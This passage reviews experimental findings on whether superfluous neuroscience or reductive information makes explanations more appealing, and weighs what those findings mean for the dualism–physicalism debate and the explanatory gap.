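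Hopkins and colleagues concluded that people like reductive explanations in general. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had concluded in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) that the preference is specific to neuroscience, and suggested that people believe the brain is the best explanation of the mind. Both conclusions now look less secure. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations* (2025), Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues failed to find the general preference in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought or changing over time. The evidence is better for neuroscience. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin first released as *Neuroscience Explanations Really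 Do Satisfy (NERDS)* in 2023, found a modest effect that varied considerably between studies.

Dualists might use these results to suggest that physicalists find "pain is a brain process" satisfying only because it mentions the brain, while physicalists might use Gottlieb and Lombrozo's to suggest that dualists are merely expressing a common bias about private states. Both suggestions have only weak support, because most participants were not philosophers and the experts in Weisberg's study resisted the irrelevant neuroscience. A bias can also lead people to a true conclusion, so we still have to assess the arguments.

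The experiments also addressed different questions from the one in dispute. Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked what science could one day explain, and Weisberg and Hopkins asked how good particular explanations were. To study the intuition behind the explanatory gap, researchers would have to ask people whether anything about a pain would be left to explain if neuroscientists had explained everything the pain does.
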